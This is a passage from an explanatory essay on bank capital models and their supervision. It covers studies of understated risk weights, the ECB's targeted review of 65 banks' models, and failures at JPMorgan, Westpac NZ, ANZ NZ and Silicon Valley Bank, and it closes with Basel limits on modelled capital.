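The broadest study covers whole banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche followed 115 banks from 21 countries between 2004 and 2010 and found that the ratio of RWA to total assets was lower after supervisors approved a bank's credit models (VoxEU, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*).

Much of that decline could have causes other than banks understating risk. A bank applies for approval because it expects its loans to qualify for lower weights, and once it has a model, it has a reason to move into safer lending. Better measurement could also lower the average weight. Mariathasan and Merrouche still found a decline after controlling for the types of asset the banks held. It was steeper at banks with little capital, in countries with a weak legal framework for supervision, and where one supervisor oversaw many banks with approved models.

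On its own this is weaker evidence than the loan studies. Two banks' company loans can differ greatly in quality, and a bank's published totals do not show whether its borrowers later defaulted. But it adds a link with supervision, which the German and American studies were not designed to test. The decline is steeper under weak or stretched supervisors, as the inequality predicts when the chance of detection is low, and as Colliard's theory predicts when a national supervisor prefers not to look.

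### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

This evidence suggests that the problem lies in the level of banks' risk estimates rather than in how they rank borrowers. Banks rank borrowers similarly, and the gaps that Behn and colleagues and Plosser and Santos measured are in the level. A supervisor who tests only whether a model separates good borrowers from bad ones will therefore approve a biased model. The gaps also tend to be larger where a low figure is easiest to defend. The EBA's spread is widest for the incremental risk charge, the Basel Committee's was widest for governments, and Plosser and Santos found more bias for opaque companies.

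The evidence conflicts on how much to worry about banks understating risk. National supervisors reviewed the EBA's outliers and accepted most of the banks' explanations, while the econometric studies found bias linked to capital in Germany, in the United States and across 21 countries. Both can be true, because a supervisor can accept each bank's method as reasonable and still miss that banks short of capital keep choosing the lenient one.

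The German and 21-country results also cover an earlier period, the first years of model-based lending requirements, before the ECB reviewed euro area models and the EBA tightened the rules on estimating PD and LGD. The EBA has since found that the spread of PDs narrowed in several types of lending between 2015 and 2024, though it found no clear trend for LGD. Today's PDs are probably less biased than those Behn and colleagues studied, but the narrower spread is only indirect evidence of that, because banks can converge on a figure that is too low.

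Studies of trading seem to contradict one another more directly, since several found that banks' VaRs were too high in calm years. But a bank can usually set its VaR too high and still lower it when capital runs short. For example, a bank might normally have one exception every two years, far fewer than an accurate model would produce. If its exceptions triple when it lowers its VaR, it will have three in two years and stay comfortably in Basel's green zone. The backtest can detect a VaR that is too low, but not a cautious bank becoming less cautious when its capital is thin.

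The researchers also disagree about the remedy. Behn and colleagues argued for simpler and more transparent rules, a position close to Blum's case for a capital minimum that ignores reported risk. The Basel Committee later restricted the use of models for some kinds of lending. In Leitner and Yilmaz's theory, however, a bank with less to gain from a model may also learn less about its own borrowers, which is a reason for caution.

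A supervisor can't use any of these studies to identify which banks have biased models. An average over thousands of loans is good evidence that the incentive to understate risk affects banks as a group, but a single bank can still say that its low estimate comes from better data or safer customers. To test that claim, someone has to examine the bank's model and data. When the ECB's inspectors did this, the corrections they required increased banks' risk-weighted assets.

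## What the European Central Bank found when it inspected 65 banks

Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB examined the internal capital models of 65 euro area banks, which together held more than 85% of the assets of the banks it supervised directly. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes the project, which was the largest its banking supervisors had run.

### How the inspections worked

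The ECB spent the first year preparing. It wrote a guide to how it interpreted the rules on internal models, a common set of inspection techniques, and standard data requests that inspection teams sent to every bank. Inspectors then carried out 200 on-site investigations between 2017 and 2019.

The ECB inspected nearly every approved model for market risk and for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults before settling. Banks had too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or showed signs of performing badly, such as criticism from the bank's own validators or odd results in the EBA's comparisons. The chosen models covered 66% of the relevant lending. The ECB wanted a representative sample, but because it chose models partly for signs of poor performance, the results probably make the average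 credit model look worse than it was.

An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, 14 of them on site. Teams averaged seven to nine people, depending on the type of model. An ECB or national official led every team, and many of the other members were consultants, especially in the work on data and computer systems.

Inspectors from different countries might grade the same fault differently, so an expert from another national authority or from the ECB generally checked each draft report. Specialists later compared the finished reports and added findings where one team had left out a fault that others had recorded. These checks made the results comparable between banks, but they could not reveal a mistake in the guide itself, because everyone worked from it.

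### What was wrong with the models

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two most severe grades, F3 and F4. The table leaves out 766 findings on the quality of credit data and 45 on governance.

| Type of model | Investigations | Findings | Average per investigation | Share graded F3 or F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail and small-business loans | 85 | 2,000 | 24 | 30% |
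| Low-default loans, such as those to large companies and banks | 76 | about 1,700 | 22 | 38% |
| Market risk | 31 | more than 900 | 29 | 26% |
| Counterparty credit risk | 8 | 236 | 29 | 23% |

LGD was the weakest part of the credit models. Of the retail and small-business investigations that reviewed LGD, 95% produced at least one severe finding on it, compared with 67% for PD. To measure a loss, a bank must trace every payment it receives after a default, sometimes for many years, and subtract its collection costs. In about a third of cases, banks could not connect a restructured loan to the original one. About a third of banks did not explicitly account for unfinished recoveries, although the rules require them to use every default.

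Some of the faults in estimating probability of default (PD) were simple. In one of the ECB's illustrations, a bank's borrowers increase from 500 to 2,400 over seven years while the yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Inspectors found that several banks instead divided total defaults by total borrowers, which in this example gives 2.7% because the years with more borrowers and lower default rates count for more. The choice of years matters more. In another illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–17 but 0.8% over 2013–17.

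Banks often had little default history of their own for low-default loans. In 54% of the investigations that covered LGD, the estimates did not come from the bank's actual losses. Many banks used outside or pooled default data to estimate PD, but in 57% of those cases they had not properly checked whether the borrowers in the data resembled their own.

On market risk, many banks still failed to remove fees and commissions from the results they used for backtesting. Eleven of the 19 models for the incremental risk charge used probabilities of default below 0.01%, typically for governments with very good ratings. Eight banks calculated the 99th percentile of losses in a way that lowered their capital requirement compared with the method in the ECB's guide, and another eight did so in a way that raised it. Because these departures went in both directions, they look like honest mistakes.

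### The effect on capital

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to corrections. It issued 253 supervisory decisions after the investigations, imposing at least one limitation in 74% of them and approving a material model change in 30%. Together, the limitations and changes raised the RWA of the models under review by 12%, or about €275 billion. More than 90% of the increase came from credit models.

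The core capital ratio, which is shareholders' equity divided by RWA, fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points per bank, with a median of 0.51. For a bank with a ratio of 15%, the average fall means that total RWA rose by about 5%. Individual investigations raised RWA by a median of 10% and an average of 26%, so a minority of models must have needed very large corrections.

Most corrections to PD were modest. Almost two-thirds of the multipliers the ECB imposed were between 1.1 and 1.2. In the earlier example of a €10 billion portfolio of one-year loans, with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 40% and R held at 20%, a multiplier of 1.15 would raise required capital from about €542 million to about €592 million.

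Sometimes the inspectors could tell that an LGD estimate was unreliable but not how far off it was. The ECB then set a floor, usually the value that regulators set for banks without permission to estimate LGD themselves. In a few cases it doubted both PD and LGD, and set the floor at the level of the standardised approach. The model then saved the bank no capital, much as if the ECB had revoked its permission, but the bank could choose to repair the model or give it up.

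### What the inspectors found about validators

The ECB assessed how 55 banks governed their credit models by sending questionnaires, reading the banks' documents and making short visits. It then sent all 55 banks letters that together listed 639 deviations from its reading of the rules. At 21 banks it also found outright breaches, and it recorded 45 formal findings. Internal validation accounted for 14 of these findings, more than any other topic.

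The faults match the conditions for effective challenge in SR 11-7, which are incentives, competence and influence. On incentives, some banks had not made their validation unit properly independent. In a newsletter article, *The targeted review of internal models* (2019), the ECB said that some had also failed to ensure that the staff who validated a model had not helped to develop it. On competence, validators often lacked suitable tests, especially for backtesting and for overrides. On influence, inspectors in the low-default investigations found banks with no threshold at which a bad test result required action, and no plan for who would fix the model or when.

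Some internal audit departments also lacked staff or skills, and many banks had no process to make sure senior managers understood the rating systems they approved.

In the on-site investigations of counterparty models, 60 of the 236 findings concerned validation, and all eight banks had at least one of these. Model developers were still mainly responsible for backtesting and for benchmarking the pricing methods, and at four of the eight banks the validators did not challenge that work enough. At the 31 banks with market risk models, inspectors recorded 91 findings on validation and internal backtesting. Five of those banks backtested their trading portfolio only as a whole.

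This evidence is limited because the governance review relied heavily on what banks wrote about themselves, and the closer inspection of counterparty models covered only eight banks. The ECB judged that most banks' governance was adequate under the rules then in force but short of the standards due to replace them. It also believed, but could not demonstrate, that weak governance affected RWA less than modelling choices did. This is a slightly odd defence of validators, since their main task is to question modelling choices.

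The ECB gave no figure for how many of the 5,800 findings the banks' own validators had already reported. The figure matters because the remedy depends on whether managers ignored faults that validators had reported or validators missed faults that a visiting team could find in 14 weeks.

### Whether banks had hidden €275 billion of risk

The project report gives reasons for caution about treating the whole increase as risk that banks had failed to count. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) treated it that way, and the ECB's press release (2021) encouraged this reading by stating that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

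The €275 billion is the sum of supervisors' corrections and does not measure the average error in banks' models. Where the ECB set a floor because nobody could measure the error, the increase reflects doubt about the estimate as well as any known shortfall. The ECB also imposed limitations where models were seriously deficient or understated RWA, but it had no reason to limit a model for overstating risk.

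Not every finding means that a bank had ignored a clear rule. National supervisors had interpreted some requirements differently from one another before the ECB took over in 2014, and most countries had no explicit guidance on how many years of default data a bank should use. About 7% of the findings on retail and small-business models did not relate to any binding requirement.

Other omissions make the figure too low. Some banks improved their models before the inspectors came, withdrew applications they expected to fail, or asked to return to simpler methods. The total also leaves out the repairs that banks were obliged to make later. Supervisors explained in the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* that they could not estimate the effect of these repairs in advance because it depended on how each bank chose to comply.

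The review is good evidence that many models broke the rules in ways that lowered capital requirements, but much weaker evidence of concealment. It did not test the corrected figures against later losses, whereas Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates with the defaults that followed.

The ECB also reported that banks' average LGDs for low-default loans varied less after its corrections. It got that result from a simulation that moved many unsecured loans to the same floor of 45%, which would bring banks' estimates closer together whether or not 45% is accurate.

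### What the review cost

The ECB said that on-site investigations take a lot of time, effort and money, but its report gave no total. GlobalCapital's *TRIM* put the expected cost at 15% of the 2017 supervision budget. According to Central Banking's *Internal model review is ECB’s second-largest supervisory project, Nouy says*, the ECB's supervision fees for banks were to rise 10% that year, partly to pay for the review. The on-site phase alone took about 24,000 person-weeks, or more than 500 years of work for one person, if everyone on the teams worked full time.

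The ECB could not have carried out the inspections with its own staff alone, so it hired consultants and moved inspectors from other kinds of inspection. Consulting firms that inspect banks may also sell them advice, so their contracts required them to keep inspection staff apart from other teams and to wait before taking related work. ECB staff also checked for conflicts of interest before each assignment.

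In 2019 the ECB expected to finish the project in the first half of 2020. It paused new decisions for six months during the pandemic and closed the project in April 2021, with 55 of the 253 decisions still in preparation. Banks had less than 12 months to meet a quarter of the obligations, 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of them, and longer to meet the rest.

Even before 2016, the ECB had too few inspectors to handle banks' requests for model approvals. The review made the shortage worse because banks had to change their models to fix the faults, and many of those changes also needed approval. This was part of the pressure that led to the faster procedure of October 2026.

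### The repair programme and the ECB's growing confidence

The EBA began to repair the rules in the same year that the ECB began its review. The EBA issued standards and guidelines that gave banks fewer choices, starting with a common definition of default in September 2016.

Discounting shows why this was necessary. Money recovered years after a default is worth less than money today, so banks have to discount it, but they used many different rates. Suppose a borrower defaults on €100 and the bank recovers €20 after two years, €10 after three and €5 after four. At a rate of 5.5%, in line with the EBA's guidelines and the interest rates of the time, the LGD is 69.5%. At 2% it is 66.7%, and the bank needs 4% less capital. Only 4% of the low-default LGD models used a rate in line with the guidelines. The guidelines did not become binding until January 2022, so the ECB could only recommend that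 banks follow them.

In March 2026 the ECB attributed its growing confidence in banks' models to both projects. The fall in findings per investigation, from an average of 29 in the review to the 17 that the ECB reported in August 2023, offers some support, though the share in the higher grades hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the review had sought out credit models that seemed to perform badly, while later investigations mostly followed banks' own applications. It is also weak evidence about validators. A second governance review of the same 55 banks would show much better whether they have improved.

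### Where an inspector can prove a fault

Where the rules prescribe a method, as they do for default rates, inspectors could show that a bank had departed from it, and the ECB usually ordered a change. Where the rules leave the choice to the bank, such as which borrower characteristics to use in a rating, the ECB more often told the bank to document, analyse or justify what it had done.

Inspectors could still find problems that no outcome test would reveal. A portfolio with no defaults passes any backtest, but an inspector can see that the bank estimated its default probabilities from data on another bank's very different customers. Intent is harder to establish, because a bank that leaves out the crisis years for lack of records produces the same low estimate as one that leaves them out to hold less capital.

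A model can follow every rule and still be wrong about the next recession, so the ECB went too far when it wrote that, once banks had fixed the faults, "there should be no doubt as to the reliability of these models". Only defaults and recoveries can show whether a model's estimates are right, and that evidence arrives slowly. Some banks in the review had set a time limit after which they treated a retail or small-business recovery as finished. The limits ranged from 3 to 15 years, so the final losses on some loans that defaulted in 2021 may not be known until 2036.

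## Cases in which a model or its reviewers failed

The ECB published its findings as totals for 65 banks, but official inquiries into JPMorgan Chase, Westpac New Zealand, ANZ New Zealand and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) show how individual bad models got past the people who should have stopped them. JPMorgan and SVB each changed a model while over their own risk limits, and the change made the risk look smaller. The two New Zealand banks used models that their supervisor had not approved, apparently without meaning to break the rules.

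### JPMorgan Chase, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office mainly invested the bank's surplus deposits, but it also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. By early 2012 its London positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the person behind them the "London Whale". The positions lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

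In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank's VaR over its limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and other senior executives approved a temporary increase in the limit. At the end of the month the Chief Investment Office switched to a new VaR model, which halved the portfolio's reported VaR and ended the breach. The traders then took on more risk. Between January and April the office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, by the Senate subcommittee's count. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

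A VaR limit restrains traders only as well as the model measures their risk. Suppose a portfolio has a limit of €100 million and a reported VaR of €130 million. The traders have to cut their positions by almost a quarter. If a new model halves the reported VaR to €65 million, they can instead increase their positions by about half.

Part of the fall at JPMorgan came from a mistake in a spreadsheet. The model estimated volatility from daily changes in market rates, and the modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old rate and the new one. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

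$$\text{intended: } \frac{r_1-r_0}{(r_0+r_1)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{used: } \frac{r_1-r_0}{r_0+r_1}$$

If a rate rises from 100 to 102, the intended formula gives a change of 1.98% and the spreadsheet gives 0.99%. Because the spreadsheet halves every daily change, the estimated volatility is half what it should be, and VaR falls with it. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the error had lowered the VaR (Treasury & Risk, *Spreadsheet Snags*, 2013). It could not say by how much, partly because it did not know whether the error affected every instrument. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the new method itself, which the traders had wanted because they thought the old model was too cautious.

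The model had passed internal review. Its developer had never built a VaR model before and worked for the traders rather than the risk managers, which bank policy allowed, according to the summary of the Senate report in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an article on the investors' website Insider Monkey. He was also under pressure to finish quickly.

A separate Model Review Group had to approve the result. It compared the model's VaR with profits and losses on only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the developer told it that the office lacked the data for a longer test. Even over all of the roughly 42 trading days in two months, a model whose VaR covers losses on 97% of days instead of 99% has a 28% chance of producing no exceptions. The reviewers also knew that staff copied data by hand from one spreadsheet to another every day. They approved the model on the understanding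 that the office would automate the process, but it never did.

SR 11-7, which restricts the use of seriously flawed models, was ten months old by then. The Model Review Group was independent of the traders and had the authority to refuse the new model, but it made little use of either. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website, argues that the review concentrated on whether the new method was defensible and gave too little weight to the fact that the request came from the office whose breach the model would end.

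The OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, received reports of the breaches. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the OCC did not investigate them, did not question a model that cut the portfolio's reported risk so sharply, and did not notice when some of the Chief Investment Office's monthly reports stopped arriving. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversaw the parent company, had planned to examine the Chief Investment Office but did not (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

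JPMorgan conceded much of this early. Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published that July, called the office's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter poor. In January 2013 the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to repair its risk controls. In September it agreed to pay $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and about $220 million to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In October the US derivatives regulator added a $100 million penalty. The penalties totalled roughly $1 billion, about a sixth of the trading loss, and also covered faults unrelated to the VaR model, such as traders overstating the value of their positions.

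The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers a portfolio's reported risk or capital requirement when a bank starts using it. The ECB's 98% floor of October 2026 is a similar precaution in the approval of changes to credit models.

### Westpac New Zealand, 2017

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises the country's banks, historically did not inspect them on site to check that they complied with its rules, according to Deloitte's *Section 95* (2019), a review of ANZ that the Reserve Bank ordered. Instead, it relied heavily on signed statements in which every bank director declared, twice a year, that the bank had met the conditions of its registration and had adequate systems to control its risks.

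Westpac had been allowed to use internal capital models since 2008. In 2017 the supervisor made the bank commission an independent review of whether it had kept to the terms. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Westpac capital requirements increased after breaching regulatory obligations* (2017) reports that the bank was using 35 capital models, 17 of them without approval, and had used another 32 since 2008, 21 of them without approval. In total, 38 of 67 models lacked approval, too many to be occasional slips. The bank had also failed to set up the systems and controls that its permission required. It did not dispute the findings.

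Public documents do not show whether the unapproved models understated risk, and they contain little about who inside Westpac had challenged them. The supervisor accepted that Westpac had not deliberately tried to reduce its capital and noted that the bank appeared to have stayed well above its required level. According to Westpac's statement on the news site Scoop, the review covered its credit models and how far it had sought approval to change them.

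The breach took nine years to come to light, though the supervisor could have found it itself. The supervisor should have known which models it had approved, so a yearly list from the bank of the models in use would have exposed the gap.

Once the facts were known, the supervisor quickly raised Westpac's minimum total capital from 8% to 10% of risk-weighted assets, on top of the usual 2.5% buffer, and gave the bank 18 months to repair its systems or risk losing its permission to use internal models. Westpac also agreed to keep its total capital above 15.1%. It already had 16.1%, so it did not need to raise money, but it lost most of its freedom to pay capital out or lend more against it.

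Two years later, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand let Westpac keep its permission and ended the two extra percentage points of required capital on 31 December 2019 (*Westpac successfully completes remediation process*, 2019). It credited changes in the bank's processes, governance and staffing, and a set of new credit models for which the bank had applied for approval. It now considered Westpac a leader among its peers in several areas, though the bank still had to meet some continuing requirements. The firm deadline, the extra capital required until the work was finished and the credible threat to the permission seem to have worked, although the only public judgement of the result comes from the authority that designed the remedy.

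### ANZ New Zealand, 2019

ANZ had permission to model its operational risk, but in December 2014 it retired the approved model without the supervisor's approval. From then on it increased the model's last result every year in line with the bank's growth, according to ANZ's *Operational Risk Capital non-compliance* (2019). The bank's staff believed that the supervisor had approved this method.

Scaling up an old result accounts for a bank's growth but not for other changes in its risks, so ANZ's capital figure would not have changed if it had replaced a major computer system or faced many legal claims. In May 2019 the supervisor revoked the permission and moved ANZ to the standardised approach. According to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank censures ANZ* (2019), this raised ANZ's minimum capital for operational risk by around 60%, to NZ$760 million, which implies an earlier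 figure of about NZ$475 million. The increase does not prove that the earlier figure was too low, because the standardised approach usually requires more capital.

The breach lasted more than four years, and ANZ's directors attested to compliance throughout. Deloitte traced it to a failure to follow the usual confirmation procedure and to confusion over roles in the bank's risk teams. Staff who joined later trusted verbal assurances that the method was approved. Internal audit checked the conditions of registration every year and audited compliance with the capital rules in 2018, but did not find the problem. In some of the sign-offs behind the directors' statements, the signer stated only that nothing had come to their attention, which could be true even if they had not checked.

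ANZ's reviewers were independent enough to ask for the letter of approval, and asking for it took no statistical skill. Deloitte blamed a lack of challenge and a complacent approach, particularly in the risk function, and found no evidence of intent to deceive. It also said that the supervisor's 2017 letter on directors' statements and the review of Westpac the same year could each have prompted ANZ to check its own models.

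The supervisor did not know that ANZ was not using its approved model until the bank reported it on 8 April 2019, after a compliance review that the supervisor had encouraged. ANZ described the error as isolated. In June the supervisor ordered two independent reviews, partly because ANZ's directors had attested to compliance during the breach (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2019). In November, during the second review, Deloitte and ANZ found that the bank had also been using unapproved credit models for about ten years.

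The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *ANZ capital requirements s95 report completed* (2020) reports that the second review found further breaches of the capital rules, and attributes them to a lack of rigour in the bank's past processes. The Reserve Bank also required an outside party to confirm that ANZ had carried out all the recommendations of the first review. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2022) reported that by 2022 the complacency had gone and the bank had adopted a "show me, don't tell me" approach to governance.

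Revocation was a fairly mild penalty because the supervisor was already proposing to move every bank to a standardised approach for operational risk. Its main effect was that ANZ lost its permission before its competitors were likely to lose theirs. ANZ also kept its permission for credit models, even after the unapproved ones came to light.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 to 2023

SVB took large deposits from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The model that measured this risk was not an internal capital model, so SVB did not need a supervisor's approval to change it.

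The bank measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. It forecast its interest income over the next year, and it used a model to estimate how much its *economic value of equity* would fall if rates rose. Economic value of equity is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. The estimated loss depends on how long depositors will leave their money in the bank at low interest.

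Suppose a bank owns €100 million of bonds and owes depositors €90 million, so its economic value is €10 million. If rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose 6%, or €6 million. The present value of the deposits also falls, which offsets part of that loss. If the bank assumes that depositors will move their money fairly soon, the deposits' value might fall by 2%, or €1.8 million, for a net loss of €4.2 million, or 42% of the bank's economic value. If it assumes that depositors will stay much longer, then with the same bonds and deposits, the deposits' value might fall by 5%, or €4.5 million, for a net loss of €1.5 million, or 15%.

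In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. It had broken its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the change in assumption poorly supported, because the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, its customers were unusual, and depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise fast. Between March and July 2022 the bank also removed the hedges that would have protected its income if rates kept rising. Later that year it was over the limit again.

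The bank did the same with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022 the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October management changed the assumptions about lending commitments and payments during the day, which reduced the requirement by about $13 billion. The reviewers could not determine what management had intended, but said that changing assumptions is not an acceptable way to get back within a limit.

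Nobody inside SVB stopped either change. The risk group that should have challenged the treasury team collaborated with it instead. Internal auditors had reported wrong data inputs and weak governance of the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get them fixed. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the first change, and the post stayed empty until December. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept covered only the short-term income measure. Its risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

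SVB did not backtest the model either. The model had forecast that rising rates would increase the bank's interest income, but by the autumn of 2022 its accounts showed that income was falling.

### Why the supervisors at SVB were slow

Federal Reserve examiners saw SVB's breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2020 one examiner proposed a written advisory on the bank's failure to act, but the supervisors issued no formal finding. An internal Federal Reserve report mentioned the breach at the end of 2021. In January 2022 SVB told its supervisors that it was considering a longer assumed life for its deposits, which did not match its experience, and they recorded no concern. In June 2022 another internal report listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses on securities relative to their capital, and SVB was bigger than any bank ranked above it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional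 Topics*.

On 15 November 2022, supervisors issued their first formal finding on SVB's interest-rate model. They called its simulations unreliable because the bank's income had fallen when the model predicted a rise. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the next day California's banking regulator closed the bank before the supervisors had issued the lower rating. The supervisors had postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023.

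The review offers several explanations. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, which moved the bank from a supervisory team for smaller banks to one for large banks. The smaller-bank team had given one examiner two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and investments, sometimes along with liquidity and model risk. It also left a satisfactory rating, and the new team was reluctant to lower a rating only months old without more examination work. Profits were good and no losses had appeared, so supervisors treated weak risk management as a lesser problem. They also gave the bank credit for progress instead of assessing what it still had to fix.

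The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also says that supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus when they should have acted. It attributes this partly to a change of policy after 2018 that emphasised reducing the burden on banks and requiring more proof from supervisors.

Other investigators broadly agreed that supervisors had responded too slowly. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's growing risk. According to a later study by Rosengren and Comati, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concentrated on the need to escalate problems sooner. The policy change cannot fully explain the slow response, since it did not prevent examiners from recording that the bank had broken its own limit.

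A prompt finding on the model might not have saved SVB, which failed because uninsured depositors fled and it could not raise cash against its bonds quickly enough. But an honest figure in April 2022 would have shown that the bank was over its limit, and management would have had eleven months to reduce the risk.

### How the responses compare

| Bank | Main response | Time before the fault came to light | Time from then to the main response |
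|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Orders to repair controls, then fines of about $1 billion | Over 3 months | 8 months to the orders, 16 to the first fines |
| Westpac NZ | Added capital and a threat to its permission | Up to 9 years | Within the year of the review |
| ANZ NZ | Lost its permission for operational risk, which added capital | Over 4 years | Under 2 months |
| SVB | Formal warning about the model | Examiners knew of the limit breaches from 2020 | About 2 years |

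The New Zealand supervisor took a long time to learn of the faults but acted quickly once it did, although neither bank had suffered a loss. The breaches were easy to prove because a model either has approval or lacks it. At SVB, no rule set how long a bank could assume its deposits would stay, and the Federal Reserve's guidance on interest-rate risk was general, so an examiner would have had to argue that a profitable bank's judgement was unreasonable. However, the New Zealand method finds only breaches of permission. If Westpac had obtained approval for its 67 models, they would all have passed the same check, whatever their quality.

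Westpac and ANZ in New Zealand paid no fines over their models. For their carelessness, they had to hold more capital or lost permission to use a model. The ECB fined another bank €6.2 million for going beyond its permission, but that bank had known about the breach. The New Zealand penalties may deter banks more than fines do, because a bank can lose hundreds of millions in capital relief.

Better validation methods would have helped some of the four banks more than others. JPMorgan's reviewers needed a longer test and the willingness to refuse approval. SVB's auditors had already found faults but needed someone senior to act on them. At ANZ, a clerk following a checklist could have ended the breach in 2015.

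### What case reports leave out

These four cases cannot show how often reviewers fail, because the public knows about them only because something went wrong. The Federal Reserve normally keeps its supervisory letters confidential, and it released SVB's because of what its *Preface* (2023) called the exceptional nature of the events. If a validator at another bank had refused to let the treasury team lengthen its deposit assumptions in April 2022, there would have been no failure and no report. New Zealand comes closest to providing a rate, since unapproved models came to light at two of the four banks with permission to use their own. They surfaced only in special reviews that the supervisor had ordered or encouraged, so two may be an undercount.

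Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this and noted that its staff wrote the SVB review in under seven weeks. Examiners in 2021 had to worry about many other banks with weak models and long-dated bonds, most of which survived.

The investigators had interests of their own. The Federal Reserve was judging its own staff, and JPMorgan's task force was judging its colleagues. ANZ commissioned Deloitte's review with the supervisor's approval. Deloitte stated that its work was not a forensic investigation and gave no assurance that the information it received was complete. The Senate inquiry, which was the most independent of both the bank and the regulators, criticised them most harshly.

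Successful challenges occasionally appear in these records. In 2017, staff at ANZ were opening a new credit facility for a large company and reviewed how the bank had calculated capital for such facilities since 2008. They found no document confirming that the supervisor had approved the method. The heads of finance and risk asked the supervisor, which said that the method broke the rules. ANZ disclosed the breach in its statement for September 2018 and adopted a more cautious calculation. The supervisor took no enforcement action, partly because the bank had raised the matter itself. During those months ANZ was still using its unapproved method for operational risk, and nobody had asked for evidence of approval.

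## When regulators stopped accepting whole classes of model

The ECB spent five years correcting banks' internal models one at a time. Regulators can also forbid a whole type of model, so that every bank uses a standard method and nobody has to judge whether a particular bank's version is good enough. The Basel Committee did this for some models in December 2017, and US regulators proposed to go further in March 2026.

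### The end of operational risk models

Under Basel II, banks that modelled their operational risk had to hold enough capital to cover the losses in all but one year in a thousand, but they needed only five years of their own loss data, or three when they first started using the models.

Five years of data say little about such rare losses. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year of more than €1 million, and the chance that one of them exceeds €*x* million is *x* to the power of −α. A lower α means more very large losses. The yearly loss that the bank should exceed only once in a thousand years is then roughly, in millions of euros:

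$$L \approx \left(\frac{10}{0.001}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Fifty losses over five years might give an estimate of 1.3 for α, with a standard error of about 0.18. At 1.3, L is about €1.2 billion. L is €3.7 billion if α is one standard error lower and €0.5 billion if α is one standard error higher. A bank could defend any figure in that range, and its supervisor could not prove the figure wrong.

The committee gave two reasons for ending the use of these models. Capital for operational risk had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and many of those losses came from misconduct and weak controls, which are hard to model.

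The standardised replacement starts from a measure of business volume based on the bank's income and expenses. For a bank with a volume of €2 billion, the baseline capital requirement is 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the second, or €270 million. A multiplier adjusts this figure for the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years. The multiplier is 1 if those losses averaged €18 million, and about 1.24 if they averaged €36 million, which raises the requirement to €335 million.

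National authorities may switch the multiplier off, and the EU and the UK have done so. A bank there with a long record of fraud losses therefore holds the same capital as a careful bank with the same volume of business. Ignoring past losses discards useful information. *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (Curti and Migueis, 2023), a Federal Reserve working paper, found that past losses help predict future ones even after allowing for a bank's other financial characteristics. The Risk Accounting Standards Board cited the paper in a 2026 comment letter to US regulators.

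### Limits on loan models

The committee treated credit models less severely. Banks may no longer use their own LGD estimates for loans to other financial institutions or to companies with more than €500 million in annual revenue, but they can still estimate the PD. The rules set the LGD on an ordinary unsecured loan at 40% for companies and 45% for financial institutions. Banks can also no longer use internal ratings for their shareholdings.

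Capital is proportional to loss given default (LGD), so a bank that estimated 20% where the rules now set 40% was holding half the capital that the new figure requires. A bank may have data on only a few recoveries on loans to large companies, and the ECB found that many banks did not base their LGD estimates for these loans on their own losses.

Where banks may still use their own estimates, the committee set minimum values. A company's PD cannot be below 0.05%, and the LGD on an unsecured company loan cannot be below 25%. On €10 billion of loans, with an LGD of 40% and R of 20% as before, a bank that estimated a PD of 0.03% would need about €43 million of capital. The minimum PD raises that to €64 million. If the true PD is 0.2%, the bank needs €181 million, so the minimum corrects only a small part of the error.

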